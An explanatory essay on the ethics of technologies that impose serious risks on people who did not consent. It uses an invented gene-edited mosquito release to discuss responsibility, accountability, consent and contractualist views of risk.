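# Power without accountability: decisions about technologies that affect people who did not consent

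## The argument and the terms it uses

In the ethics of technology, power without accountability means that a few people decide whether to build or release something that can seriously affect many others, who have no way to make them answer for it. People have long objected to such power in politics, and elections and constitutions exist partly to address that objection. Philosophers, lawyers and sociologists have since raised it about nuclear power, genetic engineering, financial systems and artificial intelligence. Critics usually object not only to bad outcomes but also to the arrangement itself, which they think wrongs people even when the technology works.

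An invented case illustrates the parts of the argument. A company has edited the genes of a mosquito so that it cannot carry the malaria parasite and passes the change on to nearly all its offspring. The company's nine directors vote to release it. They live on a different continent from Avara, a country where malaria kills thousands of people a year. Avara's health ministry grants a permit and pays a fee, and a contractor's field technician opens the cages beside a river. Within three years the edited insects have replaced the wild ones in Avara and spread to two neighbouring countries, Bessin and Corland. Bessin also has malaria, but its government never received an application. Corland got rid of malaria decades ago, so its people gain nothing, and some of them live by catching a river fish that feeds on mosquito larvae. Nobody knows whether the edited larvae will harm the fish, and the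 insects cannot be recalled.

The company is a decision-maker, meaning a person or organisation that settles whether and how to build, release or use a technology. Avara's health ministry is also one, because it could have refused the permit. The exposed people are everyone the technology may harm, whether or not they use it or benefit from it. They include the fisherman in Corland and the family in Avara whose children no longer catch malaria. Releasing the insect is a risk imposition, an act that exposes other people to a risk of harm they would not otherwise have faced. Consent is informed and voluntary agreement by someone who could have refused. Nobody in Bessin or Corland gave it, and in Avara the ministry's permit is at best a substitute for it.

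Moral philosophers judge the act of imposing a risk by more than the size of the risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Risk* (2007) contrasts throwing a brick onto a person with throwing one off a high building without checking who is below. Probabilities alone do not obviously capture the moral difference. It also matters whether people take a risk themselves, accept one that someone else imposes, or have one imposed on them that they do not accept.

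Several people were involved between the directors' vote and the release into the river. In delegation, one party, the principal, hands a decision or power to another, the agent, who then acts in the principal's place. The company was the contractor's principal, and Avara's citizens were indirectly the ministry's. When so many people take part, each may feel that the release was mostly someone else's doing, and each may receive a smaller share of the blame. This is called diffusion of responsibility. If the fish die through a chain of effects that nobody could have foreseen, there may be a responsibility gap, which is a harm for which someone ought to answer even though it would not be fitting to hold anyone responsible.

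Two more terms apply to the company even before anything has gone wrong. Moral hazard is the incentive to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. The company has that incentive because it can lose no more than it owns. People live under domination when someone else has the power to interfere with their lives and they have no control over that power. If the company could release a new strain whenever it liked, the people of Corland would live under domination even in years when it released nothing.

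### Responsible, liable, accountable

Suppose the fish do die, and a Corland newspaper reports that the company is "responsible". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain to show how many things that word can mean. Karin Boxer examines the story in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. He drank every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, though he maintained that the winter storms were responsible. The courts held him criminally and civilly responsible, and he was also morally responsible for the deaths. Storms can be responsible only in the sense of having caused something. Doctors in the story also found the captain responsible, meaning sane, and disputes about companies and ministries mostly take that capacity for granted.

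*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) turns Hart's scheme into a set of tests. To be causally responsible, an actor need only be one cause of the outcome, and a cause is a necessary element in some set of conditions that together suffice to produce it. The directors' vote, the ministry's permit and the technician's opening of the cage door all pass this test.

Role-responsibility, Hart's term for having a duty to see to something, is forward-looking. The company had a duty to test the insect, and the ministry had a duty to examine the tests. Porter and colleagues add standards for judging whether such a duty is reasonable: it should be clear, fit its context, be within the holder's abilities and not conflict with the holder's other duties. A technician whose only instruction is to stop if anything looks wrong, and who loses a day's pay by stopping, has a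 duty that meets hardly any of these standards.

To be morally responsible for an outcome is to be a fitting target of praise or blame for it. Porter and colleagues propose four conditions for blame: the actor was a cause of the outcome, could have chosen otherwise, could have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a moral duty or of the care and respect that people owe one another. The directors would probably meet all four conditions if a staff biologist had warned them about the fish, but the technician would not, because the technician knew nothing about fish.

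Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. To win a negligence claim in a common-law country, the fishermen would have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused their loss, and that the loss was of a kind the duty covers. A court might find that the company owed no duty to people in a country where it never operated. The company would then be to blame but not liable. Conversely, an employer may be liable for an employee's negligence without having done anything blameworthy. Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary for both blame and liability but sufficient for neither, so finding that the technician was one cause of the release does not by itself establish either.

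Accountability means having to answer for one's conduct to someone entitled to judge it and impose sanctions. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens calls the two parties an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane similarly include standards, judgement and sanctions in their definition.

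Accountability is distinct from each of the four senses of "responsible". A minister who explains a decision to parliament's satisfaction is accountable but blameless. A director who ignored the biologist's warning is blameworthy, but is accountable to nobody if no court, regulator or parliament can demand an explanation. Someone may also have caused a loss, or had a duty to prevent it, without having to answer to any forum. Liability arises only after somebody has suffered harm, while a forum can question decision-makers before anyone opens a cage.

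The company can also be accountable to some people and not to others. Its directors may be highly accountable to shareholders, who can dismiss them, but this does not oblige them to explain anything to a fisherman in Corland.

### Who decides, who gains and who faces the risk

In 2007 the philosophers Hermansson and Hansson proposed a way of examining cases like this one by sorting people into three roles: those who face the risk, those who benefit and those who decide. Comparing the roles yields seven questions. *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors* (Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand, 2026) restates these questions and applies them to compact nuclear reactors that a factory in one country can ship to another. For the mosquito, the answers might be as follows.

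| Roles compared | Question | The mosquito case |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed people and beneficiaries | How far do the exposed people gain from the risk? | Greatly in Avara and Bessin, not at all in Corland |
| | Is the distribution of risks and benefits fair? | Doubtful, since the fishermen carry a risk for other people's health and the company's income |
| | Could redistribution or compensation make it less unfair? | In part, through a fund for lost catches |
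| Exposed people and decision-makers | How far do those who run the risk decide on it? | Indirectly in Avara, through the ministry; not at all elsewhere |
| | Do they have all the relevant information? | No, because the company keeps its test results secret |
| | Are there exposed people whom nobody can inform or include? | Yes: young children, and everyone born after the release |
| Decision-makers and beneficiaries | Does the decision-maker gain from other people's risk? | Yes, through the fee from Avara |

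Answering these questions doesn't require probabilities, and Hermansson and Hansson meant them to accompany an ordinary risk analysis, not replace it. The people exposed to a risk sometimes help create it, for example when a community votes for one type of power plant over another. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand use Indonesia as their example of a country deciding on an unfamiliar technology. Indonesia has no commercial nuclear plants, and they write that the decision to introduce small reactors took place mainly in discussions between policymakers and manufacturers.

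One person can hold two or all three roles, so *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) makes the search for ethically problematic combinations a separate step. Most people in Avara and Bessin face the risk and benefit from it, but do not make the decision. The fishermen of Corland only face the risk. The company decides and benefits without facing any of the risk, which is the most worrying combination. An airline pilot also decides and benefits, but shares the risk by being on the aircraft.

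*Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (2025) sets out the reasons using rollups, which are systems that process cryptocurrency transactions away from the main blockchain and then record the results on it. Their operators collect fees and control upgrades, while users bear most of the loss when something fails, so operators have an incentive to take risks that users would not choose. The arrangement is also unfair and weakens accountability, because the people who bear most of the loss have no say in the decision. In 111 of the 129 projects in the study's data, operators could change the underlying contracts immediately, leaving users no time to withdraw their money first. Many of those users benefit from lower fees. According to the study, their position may be favourable in substance but is still deficient in procedure, because others made the decision. The same could be said of the family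 in Avara.

People in these different positions tend to see the same possible loss differently. Iguchi explains in *Risk Sociology and the Fukushima Nuclear Disaster* that the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann called a possible loss a "risk" when people attribute it to their own decision, and a "danger" when they attribute it to something outside themselves, whether nature or another person's choice. The death of the fish is a risk for the directors, who chose the project, and a danger for the fishermen, whom the directors excluded from the choice. Kaufmann and Wichum (2016) translate "danger" as "threat" in *Risk and Security*, and stress Luhmann's further point that people's willingness to accept a possible loss depends heavily on which of the two they think it is. Better probability estimates may therefore not end a quarrel between the company and the fishermen.

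After a loss, people dispute the label. When the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant failed in 2011, Japanese political and business leaders blamed the accident on a natural disaster beyond every scenario they had assumed. Iguchi reports that many citizens and journalists called this an evasion of responsibility.

Luhmann is only a partial ally of the argument, though. He was describing how conflicts arise, and he did not think that misconduct or a shortage of ethics explained the ecological crises of his time. He also pointed out that much serious damage builds up from countless decisions, so that nobody can trace it to a particular one. Where that is so, a complaint against a few decision-makers has trouble getting started. The mosquito case is easier, because nine people voted. (Outside Luhmann's sociology, "risk" has its ordinary meaning of a chance of harm.)

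### The four premises

With these terms the argument can be stated in four premises and a conclusion.

1. Control: a decision by a few people exposes many others to serious effects.
2. No consent: those others did not agree, and most of them could not have refused.
3. Separation: the decision-makers neither answer to the exposed people nor bear losses in proportion to the risks they impose.
4. Matching: whoever holds power over other people's serious interests ought to answer to them in proportion to that power.

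Conclusion: the arrangement wrongs the exposed people, and it ought to change.

The premises control, no consent and separation are factual claims, which may be true of one technology and false of another. Matching, or the matching principle, is a moral premise. It resembles the philosopher Hans Jonas's view that responsibility grows with power. Someone could accept every fact about the mosquito company and still reject the conclusion by rejecting the matching principle.

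Separation and matching together already condemn the company, but the premise about consent rules out the defence that the people affected accepted the risk. A mountaineer who hires a guide, knowing the guide's record and free to stay at home, has little ground for complaint about being in the guide's power. The fishermen made no such agreement. Lack of consent cannot be enough by itself to make imposing a risk wrong, however. If it were, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry observes, any resident could veto anyone else's driving in the same town. Drivers impose similar risks on one another and share the benefits of a system that allows it, whereas the fishermen impose no risk on the directors and get nothing in return. The driving example is one reason the premise about control includes the word "serious", and one reason not to treat the argument as a ban on imposing risk.

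Separation means that decision-makers do not share in the losses and do not answer to the people exposed to them. These two conditions often occur together but need not. Directors who moved their families to the river in Corland would share in the losses but could still refuse to explain themselves to anyone. Directors who had to appear before an assembly of the three countries, which could remove them, would answer to the exposed people while living safely elsewhere. The matching principle requires answerability, so only the second group would satisfy it. Sharing in the losses matters mainly because it affects the directors' decisions.

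To wrong people is to treat them in a way they can justly complain about, even if they come to no harm. In an example from the same encyclopedia entry, somebody must decide whether to reinforce a bridge before a single, very heavy transport crosses it. Without reinforcement, there is a 50% chance that the bridge will collapse. They leave it as it is, and it holds. On a theory that judges a decision purely by what actually happens, this one was right, which conflicts with common moral intuitions. Leaving the bridge alone was reckless, but the argument about power also applies to careful decisions. The mosquito company may have tested the insect for ten years, estimated the risk correctly and saved a great many lives, and by the matching principle it would still have wronged the people to whom it did not answer. Readers who object only to recklessness will disagree with the argument here.

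The conclusion also contains two claims, that the arrangement wrongs people and that it should be changed. The first is a reason for the second, but whether to change the arrangement also depends on the harm the alternatives would do, which in this case includes deaths from malaria during any delay.

### The causal claim

Many people who object to separation have the more practical worry that it makes harmful decisions more likely. The four premises do not include this causal claim about behaviour, which evidence can support or undermine.

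Invented figures can illustrate the mechanism. Suppose the release earns the company $100 million and brings everyone else $50 million of benefit, but has a 10% chance of causing $2 billion of damage. The company owns $300 million, so it can never pay more than that. Even if the law makes it pay everything it has, its expected loss is 10% of $300 million, or $30 million, which leaves it with an expected gain of $70 million. The expected damage to everybody is 10% of $2 billion, or $200 million, against total benefits of $150 million. The release therefore has an expected net loss of $50 million overall, but a company that looks only at its own accounts will go ahead.

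Real decision-makers also care about their reputations, their consciences and the people they might hurt, so whether the effect occurs in a given case, and how large it is, are empirical questions. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* surveys 129 projects and lists 32 incidents between June 2022 and August 2025, but it reports these as descriptive shares and makes no causal claim. Its figures show that operators often hold power without matching exposure to losses, though they don't show that operators who shared the users' losses would have had fewer failures.

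The moral argument and the causal claim are independent. If unaccountable companies were as careful as accountable ones, the fishermen could still object that nobody answers to them. Someone who is unconvinced by the matching principle may still want decision-makers to share in the losses because fewer fish would die.

### "Less accountability than those affected"

Critics sometimes say that decision-makers "bear less accountability than those affected". Taken literally, this is odd, because the fishermen of Corland have done nothing they need to account for. The phrase can express two different complaints.

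One complaint is that the exposed people bear the consequences. If the fish die, the fishermen lose their living, while the directors lose at most some money. This complaint is about who bears the loss, and it belongs to the second half of the premise about separation. But suffering a loss does not make someone accountable for what caused it.

The other complaint is that people with little power take the blame. This would happen if Corland's prosecutors charged the technician who opened the cages but not the directors. Porter and colleagues discuss this pattern under the name "moral crumple zone". It does happen, but the argument does not depend on it. Even if prosecutors charged neither the technician nor the directors, the directors would still owe the fishermen an explanation. How much they owe depends on how much power they had over the river, regardless of what anyone else has had to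 bear.

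## Consent to technological risk

The second premise is that the exposed people did not agree to the technology and most could not have refused it. This is plainly true in the mosquito case. It is also true of electricity, motor traffic and vaccination, which few people regard as wrongs, so the premise needs closer examination.

### What valid consent requires

The usual model of consent comes from medicine. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments on human beings, made the subject's voluntary consent essential to medical research. Over the 20th century, a similar requirement took hold in ordinary treatment. It replaced an ethos of trusting the doctor to know best, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*.

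Consent of this kind has three conditions. The person must have the relevant information, including what may go wrong and what the alternatives are. They must decide voluntarily, without force, threats or deception. And they must have a real option to refuse, which means they could avoid the risk by refusing and could bear the consequences of doing so.

A trial of a malaria drug in Avara could meet all three conditions. The mosquito release meets none of them, though only one of the failures cannot be fixed. The company could publish its test results. Nobody knows how the edited larvae will affect the fish, but volunteers in early drug trials also consent to unknown effects, provided the doctors admit that they are unknown. The company could also have asked the fishermen of Corland, without pressure, what they thought. But it could not have given each of them a way to refuse. A patient can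 refuse a drug without stopping other patients from taking it, whereas a fisherman who refuses the mosquito either gets it anyway or keeps it from everyone in three countries.

Several writers have tried to extend informed consent from medicine to engineering, land-use planning and business. Hansson argued in *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006) that these attempts fail because the concept does not suit decisions that treat affected people as a group. If each person could refuse a project, as a patient can refuse treatment of their own body, any one of them could block it for everyone else.

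A rule of unanimous consent would stop nearly everything that affects a large population, including projects that almost everybody wants. Suppose a project affects 100,000 people, each of whom would agree to it with probability 0.9999, independently of the others. On average ten people would refuse, and the probability that everyone agrees is about 1 in 22,000. For unanimity to have a 50% chance, each person's chance of refusing would have to be about 1 in 144,000. Real answers are not independent, and unanimity may well be more likely than this suggests when people share information and interests. But anyone who knows that the project needs every signature has a reason to hold out for money.

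### The right against risk and the problem of paralysis

Perhaps people have a right that others not put them at risk, which they can waive by consenting and which may have exceptions. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, gives a case that makes such a right attractive. Someone loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping man and pulls the trigger. The gun does not fire and the man never learns of it. This is a "pure" risk imposition, which Judith Jarvis Thomson discussed in "Imposing Risks" (1985). Nobody suffered injury or fear. Yet a bystander could have used force to prevent it, the state could punish it, and no amount of pleasure would justify it. People normally treat the infringement of a right in this way.

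A strict right not to be put at risk would forbid even making toast, since a toaster may start a fire that kills the neighbour. *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions* (Hayenhjelm and Wolff 2012) calls this the problem of paralysis: virtually every activity puts somebody at some risk, so such a right would leave people unable to do anything. The obvious alternative is to weigh the total benefits of a risk against its total expected harm, but this can place a very large risk on one person. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004) gives the example of a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or vent the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Expected deaths are 0.9 in the first case and 10 in the second, so the totals favour sending in the repairman. Yet a manager who refuses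 to impose so large a risk on one man is not obviously irrational. Most theorists of risk imposition look for a position between a strict right against risk and a comparison of totals.

One attempt restricts the right so that it covers only risks above some threshold. Smith's counterexample is a shooter who picks a six-chamber revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which holds a bullet. The chance of killing the sleeper is 1 in 600,000, below a threshold of, say, 1 in 500,000, but the shooter's conduct seems hardly more acceptable. Smith also takes a case from David McCarthy in which a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, giving his one neighbour a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, or in a river, giving each of a million people downstream a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. If the threshold lies between these figures, only dumping in the pond infringes a right, although the chance that dumping in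 the river harms someone is just under two in three. This second difficulty matters a good deal for technologies with a wide reach, because a decision-maker could expose a whole population without infringing anyone's right if the risk to each person were small enough.

In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997), McCarthy accepts that every risk imposition infringes a right but denies that every infringement is wrong. For example, somebody who will die without a drug may take it from another person's stockpile when there is no time to ask. That example is persuasive, but making toast also imposes a risk on others, and the reason for doing it is far weaker. If wanting toast is enough to outweigh a right, the right cannot be worth much. In *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016), Holm examined both thresholds and a duty to compensate for each infringement, and concluded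 that paralysis appears to defeat the right unless someone can adequately explain the threshold.

The shooter's intention to create a risk does not seem to explain why the shooter acts worse than the person making toast. Suppose the shooter only wants toast, which a third party will provide in return for one pull of the trigger. The shooter then has no wish to endanger anybody, but has behaved about as badly as before. Smith proposes judging a risk by how abnormal an accident would have to be, rather than how improbable. A toaster has to malfunction to set fire to a building, whereas a loaded gun can fire while working normally. This test sorts familiar cases well, but it helps less with a new technology such as an edited mosquito, because nobody yet knows what counts as normal for it.

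In Thomson's own example, she turns on her stove and accidentally causes her neighbour's death. Thomson held both that she ought not to have caused the death and that it was permissible for her to turn on the stove. These judgements seem to conflict, because she caused the death by turning on the stove. They make most sense if the first is about what happened and the second is about what she could reasonably have done at the time. Decision-makers need the second kind of guidance, because they have to choose before they know the outcome.

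Philosophers also disagree about whether a risk is itself a harm. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) describes Stephen Perry's argument that it is not, which uses the example of a workplace toxin that makes a quarter of exposed men ill. Each man either has the bodily traits that let the toxin harm him or lacks them, so the 25% figure describes the group and other people's ignorance, not the condition of any particular man. Claire Finkelstein maintains that risk is a harm. Even if Perry is right, imposing a risk can infringe a right, because people have an interest in the security of their health as well as in their health itself. Steigleder balances people's right not to have risks of relevant harm imposed on them without sufficient reason against their right, within limits, to do things that impose some risk on others. Banning all ordinary risks would take away too much freedom, while generally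 permitting serious risks would take away too much well-being.

### Prohibition or payment

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick approached the problem by picturing each person inside a boundary that others may cross with that person's consent. He asked why anyone should forbid a crossing without prior consent if the person who crosses pays for the damage, and why anyone should permit such a crossing.

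One of Nozick's two main objections to permitting every crossing that comes with payment was that the victim may get less than they would have negotiated. Compensation is full, in his sense, if it leaves the victim no worse off than if the crossing had never happened. Suppose the fishermen of Corland would accept as little as $10 million to bear the risk, and the mosquito company expects to earn $100 million from the release. Any price between those figures would benefit both sides, and in a negotiation the fishermen might get $40 million. If the company may release first and pay full compensation later, they get $10 million and the company keeps the other $90 million. Nozick called the price that a negotiation would have produced "market compensation", and thought the reliable way to discover it was to negotiate.

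The other objection is that such a system causes fear. A man who hears that someone broke an arm and received $2,000 may think that was fair. But if a stranger tells him that he might break the man's arm next month and will then pay him $2,000, the man will be afraid all month. Everyone who might be a victim feels this fear, including people who are never attacked, and no attacker compensates them for it. Nozick added that the system uses people as means and leaves their plans open to arbitrary disruption, and that money cannot compensate for some injuries.

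Forbidding every crossing without prior consent is no better. Sometimes nobody can identify the victim in advance, reach the victim in time, or do either at a reasonable cost, and a ban would then sacrifice the benefits of the act. But this excuse covers fewer cases than it may appear to. The mosquito company could not have found every person the insect would ever affect, but it knew where the river was and who fished in it. Negotiating with them was possible, though it would have been expensive and might have failed.

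Nozick listed three policies a society could adopt toward a risky act: forbid it and punish it even if no harm results, permit it if the actor compensates those who are harmed, or permit it if the actor compensates everyone put at risk. He thought the third was the fairest, but the cost of calculating and making so many payments could be enormous. He therefore considered a proposal by Charles Fried, under which people let one another impose normal risks of death in exchange for the freedom to do the same. Nozick noticed that a child who dies in traffic has borne the risk without ever using the freedom, and the fact that every adult was once a child does little to make up for this.

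Nozick did not claim to have a complete answer. He could find no principled probability at which a risk begins to violate a right, because the natural-rights tradition treats even stealing a pin as a violation and so sets no minimum harm. Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, argued that Nozick's treatment of risky acts was radically mistaken and revealed the limits of starting from a world without a state. Nozick had himself noted part of the difficulty, which is that many acts may each be harmless enough but dangerous together, and without common institutions nobody is entitled to decide which ones should go ahead.

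### Hansson's equitable system

Hansson starts from a weaker, prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by others, which holds unless something overrides it. He calls the question of what can override it the exemption problem, and approaches it by revising one rule after another.

If people may impose a risk whenever a greater benefit outweighs it, they may endanger one person for another's profit. Requiring the benefit to go to the person at risk would prohibit nearly all traffic. Hansson therefore judges the practice as a whole, as with drivers who endanger one another and share the benefits of driving. He adds that the risks and benefits people exchange need not be of the same kind. Someone who lives beside a factory might never use its product, but might use the product of a second factory whose neighbours buy from the first.

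A rule that requires only mutual advantage still has one fault. It allows a society in which the upper class lives in safety while the lower class does all the dangerous work and ends up only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Hansson therefore adds a requirement of justice. He proposes that nobody may expose a person to a risk unless the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

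The release fails this test in Corland. Hansson's approach would also require the company to show why it is acceptable to expose this particular fisherman, whereas the usual approach would require it to show that the risk of releasing the mosquito is acceptable. Because the fisherman's right still exists even when it is overridden, the company may still owe him something, such as a warning or a share in the proceeds.

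Hansson calls his criterion preliminary, and it does not settle how wide the "system" is or who decides whether it is equitable. If the system is the mosquito programme, Corland is outside it. If it is modern technology as a whole, the company can reply that the fishermen use antibiotics and outboard motors that put other people at risk, and have benefited from the exchange. If the company decides whether the system is equitable, the criterion protects nobody. The criterion also does not require anyone's agreement, because it describes conditions under which consent is not needed.

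### Judging by prospects or by outcomes

A technology that exposes each of 8 billion people to even a one-in-a-million chance of death can be expected to kill 8,000 of them. Contractualists disagree about whether imposing such a risk is permissible. They follow T. M. Scanlon in holding that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. They compare individuals' complaints one at a time and do not add them up. They would not let a person die to spare any number of others a headache, because no single headache is as bad as a death.

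Philosophers who think a risk must be justifiable to each person disagree about when to measure a person's complaint against it. Some measure it beforehand (ex ante) and discount the harm by its improbability. If an average victim would lose 40 years of life, a one-in-a-million chance of death reduces each person's life expectancy by about 21 minutes, and a technology that offers everybody a benefit worth more than that seems justifiable to everybody. Others measure the complaint by outcomes (ex post). If 8 billion people bear that risk, about 8,000 can be expected to die, and on this view each of them has an undiscounted complaint against dying. Those who hold it argue that the technology's smaller benefits cannot answer that complaint unless it also saves others from a comparable harm.

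*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) sets out and criticises Johann Frick's case for judging risky choices by each person's prospects beforehand rather than by the outcomes. Frick's example is a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of complete health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will die. If full health is rated 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the first vaccine is worth 8 to each child and the second 9.99. A guardian who cared only about one of the children would choose the second, and the same reasoning applies to every other child. Afterwards, one could tell the parents of any child who died that the choice had been in that child's interest. Scanlon had earlier judged by outcomes but changed his position and credited Frick's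 work.

Rüger replies with a case in which 26 hostages are held in glass boxes. A villain will either shoot at one box of ordinary glass, killing the woman inside, or shoot at the other 25, whose heavier glass will stop the bullets but splinter and disfigure the occupants, leaving them at 9.5 on the same scale. If everyone can see who is in the ordinary box, contractualists spare her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has one chance in 26 of being in the ordinary box. Each hostage's expected value is then about 9.62 if the villain fires at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he fires at the others, so judging by prospects means letting the woman die. It is hard to believe that her life should depend on whether the glass is opaque. Steuwer suggests in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* that contractualists should discount a complaint for objective chance but not for ignorance of who the victim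 will be. That would help the woman, though Rüger doubts that a moral theory should depend on whether objective chances exist.

Another limit on Frick's argument matters more for the mosquito. The argument depends on every child having better prospects with the uncertain vaccine, which is true of families in Avara but not of the fishermen. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, concentrates on cases like theirs, where one group takes the benefits and another only the risk. His example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and who loses an arm when debris falls from an aircraft. Ten million people like him live under flight paths, each with a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury, so we should expect about ten injuries. Suppose $500,000 would fully compensate for one. The airlines could pay that sum to each victim, or pay 50 cents in advance to each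 of the ten million. Both schemes have the same expected value for a person under the flight path, so if the airlines raised the advance payment to a dollar, a risk-neutral person would prefer it. Someone who judges only by prospects would then have to tell Jeb that the dollar was his compensation. Endörfer calls this callous, and it is difficult to disagree. If we judge by outcomes instead, flying is permissible as long as victims receive enough afterwards to make their complaints weaker than those of people who would otherwise have to give up flying.

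That makes Endörfer's preferred view less prohibitive than its critics suppose, at least where money can repair the loss. Death is harder to compensate. Nozick suggested letting people sell, during their lives, the right to any payment that would fall due if a risk killed them, but he recognised that this does not fully compensate those who die. Hayenhjelm argues in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* that it is wrong to impose a risk of reparable harm greater than anyone could realistically repair. On this view, it would be wrong for a company with $300 million to release insects that could cause $2 billion of damage.

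Both contractualist views have trouble with a risk that strikes everyone at once. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people also comes to 8,000 expected deaths, and each person's prospects are the same as when the deaths are scattered. The two risks are therefore equally acceptable if judged by prospects, and the gamble with everyone may even come out better if judged by outcomes. Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable when it is nearly certain that at least one person will suffer it, and accepts that even those who judge by outcomes might discount harms less likely than that. Scattered deaths are foreseeable by this definition, but the death of everyone is not. Most people would consider the risk to everyone worse, partly because nobody would survive to be compensated or to call anyone to account.

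### Substitutes for consent

A decision-maker who cannot obtain actual consent may claim that people would have agreed, that they agreed by using the technology, or that their government agreed for them.

Hypothetical consent is the agreement that reasonable people would give under fair conditions. John Rawls imagined them choosing the rules of society without knowing what place they would have in it or how likely each place was, and thought they would make the worst place as good as possible. John Harsanyi gave them an equal chance of being anybody, and thought they would choose the highest average welfare. Suppose a technology improves the lives of 99 people in 100 by 10 units and makes the remaining person's life worse by 100. The average rises by 8.9 units, so Harsanyi's choosers accept it. Rawls's choosers reject it if all 100 started out equal, because the worst position is now much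 worse. The imagined agreement therefore depends on a prior view about how to treat risk, which is the question it was meant to settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk adds that real uncertainty about a technology differs greatly from ignorance of who one is. Hypothetical consent can still show that an arrangement is reasonable, but not that anyone authorised it.

People who consent to a technology by using it have at least acted. A passenger who boards an aircraft, knowing the safety record and able to take the train, has accepted the risk of flying, but not on behalf of Jeb, who is on the ground. Use is also weaker evidence of consent when people have fewer alternatives. John Locke thought that a person who travels on a country's roads tacitly consents to its government. David Hume replied that this is like saying a man consents to the captain's rule by staying on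 a ship, when others carried him aboard asleep and he can leave only by jumping into the sea. A family that goes on living beside the river after the edited insects have replaced the wild ones is in much the same position.

Elected government is the best of the substitutes for consent. The permit from Avara's ministry has some legitimacy because Avara's citizens share in the decision and can remove the government that made it, but people in Corland have no vote. Even among citizens, a majority vote decides without everyone's consent. One traditional defence of voting is Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a large majority is very probably right. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on informed consent observes that this cannot explain the patient's veto, since a patient is one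 person and usually not an expert. People require a patient's consent because the body at stake is the patient's. A government cannot plausibly waive that protection for a citizen whom researchers want as a subject, though it may build a road that will slightly raise the same citizen's chance of dying. A fair vote may be enough when an imposed risk is small and shared, but it looks less like consent as the risk becomes graver and falls on fewer people.

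### People not yet born

None of the substitutes for consent works well for people who will live by the river in a hundred years. They cannot yet use the technology, vote on it or accept payment for it. Reciprocity also fails, because the present generation can endanger them without being endangered in return. But if the insect works, they will inherit a country without malaria, so the system could still meet Hansson's condition that it be to their advantage.

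The non-identity problem further complicates any complaint they might make. The release changes who survives, who moves away, and who has children and when. After enough time, most of the people living in Corland would never have existed without it. A fisherman among them cannot say the release made him worse off than he would otherwise have been, and Nozick's definition of full compensation has no baseline for him. Contractualists have a partial answer. Endörfer explains that they consider standpoints, meaning the reasons anyone in a certain position would have, and the standpoint of someone living beside a dead river exists no matter who occupies it.

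Some actions that affect future people are permissible without their consent. In *The paralysis argument*, Mogensen and MacAskill (2021) point out that many everyday actions have large long-run effects that nobody can foresee. If ordinary prohibitions on doing harm covered all such effects, people would have to try to do as little as possible, which is absurd. Mogensen and MacAskill prefer to avoid this conclusion by accepting, in practice, a demanding duty to benefit others, with a focus on the distant future. A more modest response is to limit future people's complaints to serious effects that a decision-maker could have foreseen or investigated, which would include those of an irreversible release of insects but not those of a drive to the shops.

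### The cost of delay

A refusal would harm the families of Avara, who have so far appeared mainly as people who gain. Suppose malaria kills 4,000 people a year there and Corland obtains a two-year halt for further tests on the fish. If the insect would have prevented those deaths, the halt leads to 8,000 deaths, as many as the expected deaths from a one-in-a-million risk to everyone on Earth. Nobody asked these people either. The general objection is that every choice, including the choice to wait, leaves someone with a loss they did not agree to. If so, lack of consent does not favor either choice, and we can only compare the losses.

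The objection is decisive against anyone who treats lack of consent as a veto, since lack of consent would rule out the delay as well. It also explains why decision-makers cannot avoid responsibility by doing nothing. But it does not follow that imposing a risk and withholding a benefit are morally equivalent. If the company had never invented the insect, the families of Avara would have been just as badly off, yet they could hardly accuse its directors of wronging them in the way the fishermen can. Otherwise everyone who fails to find a cure would wrong the sick. Hansson's right protects people from being exposed to risk by the actions of others, and the company's actions did not expose the families to malaria.

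Blocking a technology, however, can go beyond withholding a benefit. If Avara's ministry is ready to go ahead and a court in Corland forbids it, the court stops others from carrying out a rescue. Someone who holds back a lifeguard comes much closer to harming the swimmer than someone who fails to help because he cannot swim. The case is different if the lifeguard would have to capsize a third person's boat on the way. People in danger have a strong claim that nobody obstruct their rescue, but that claim is weaker when the rescue endangers bystanders who gain nothing from it.

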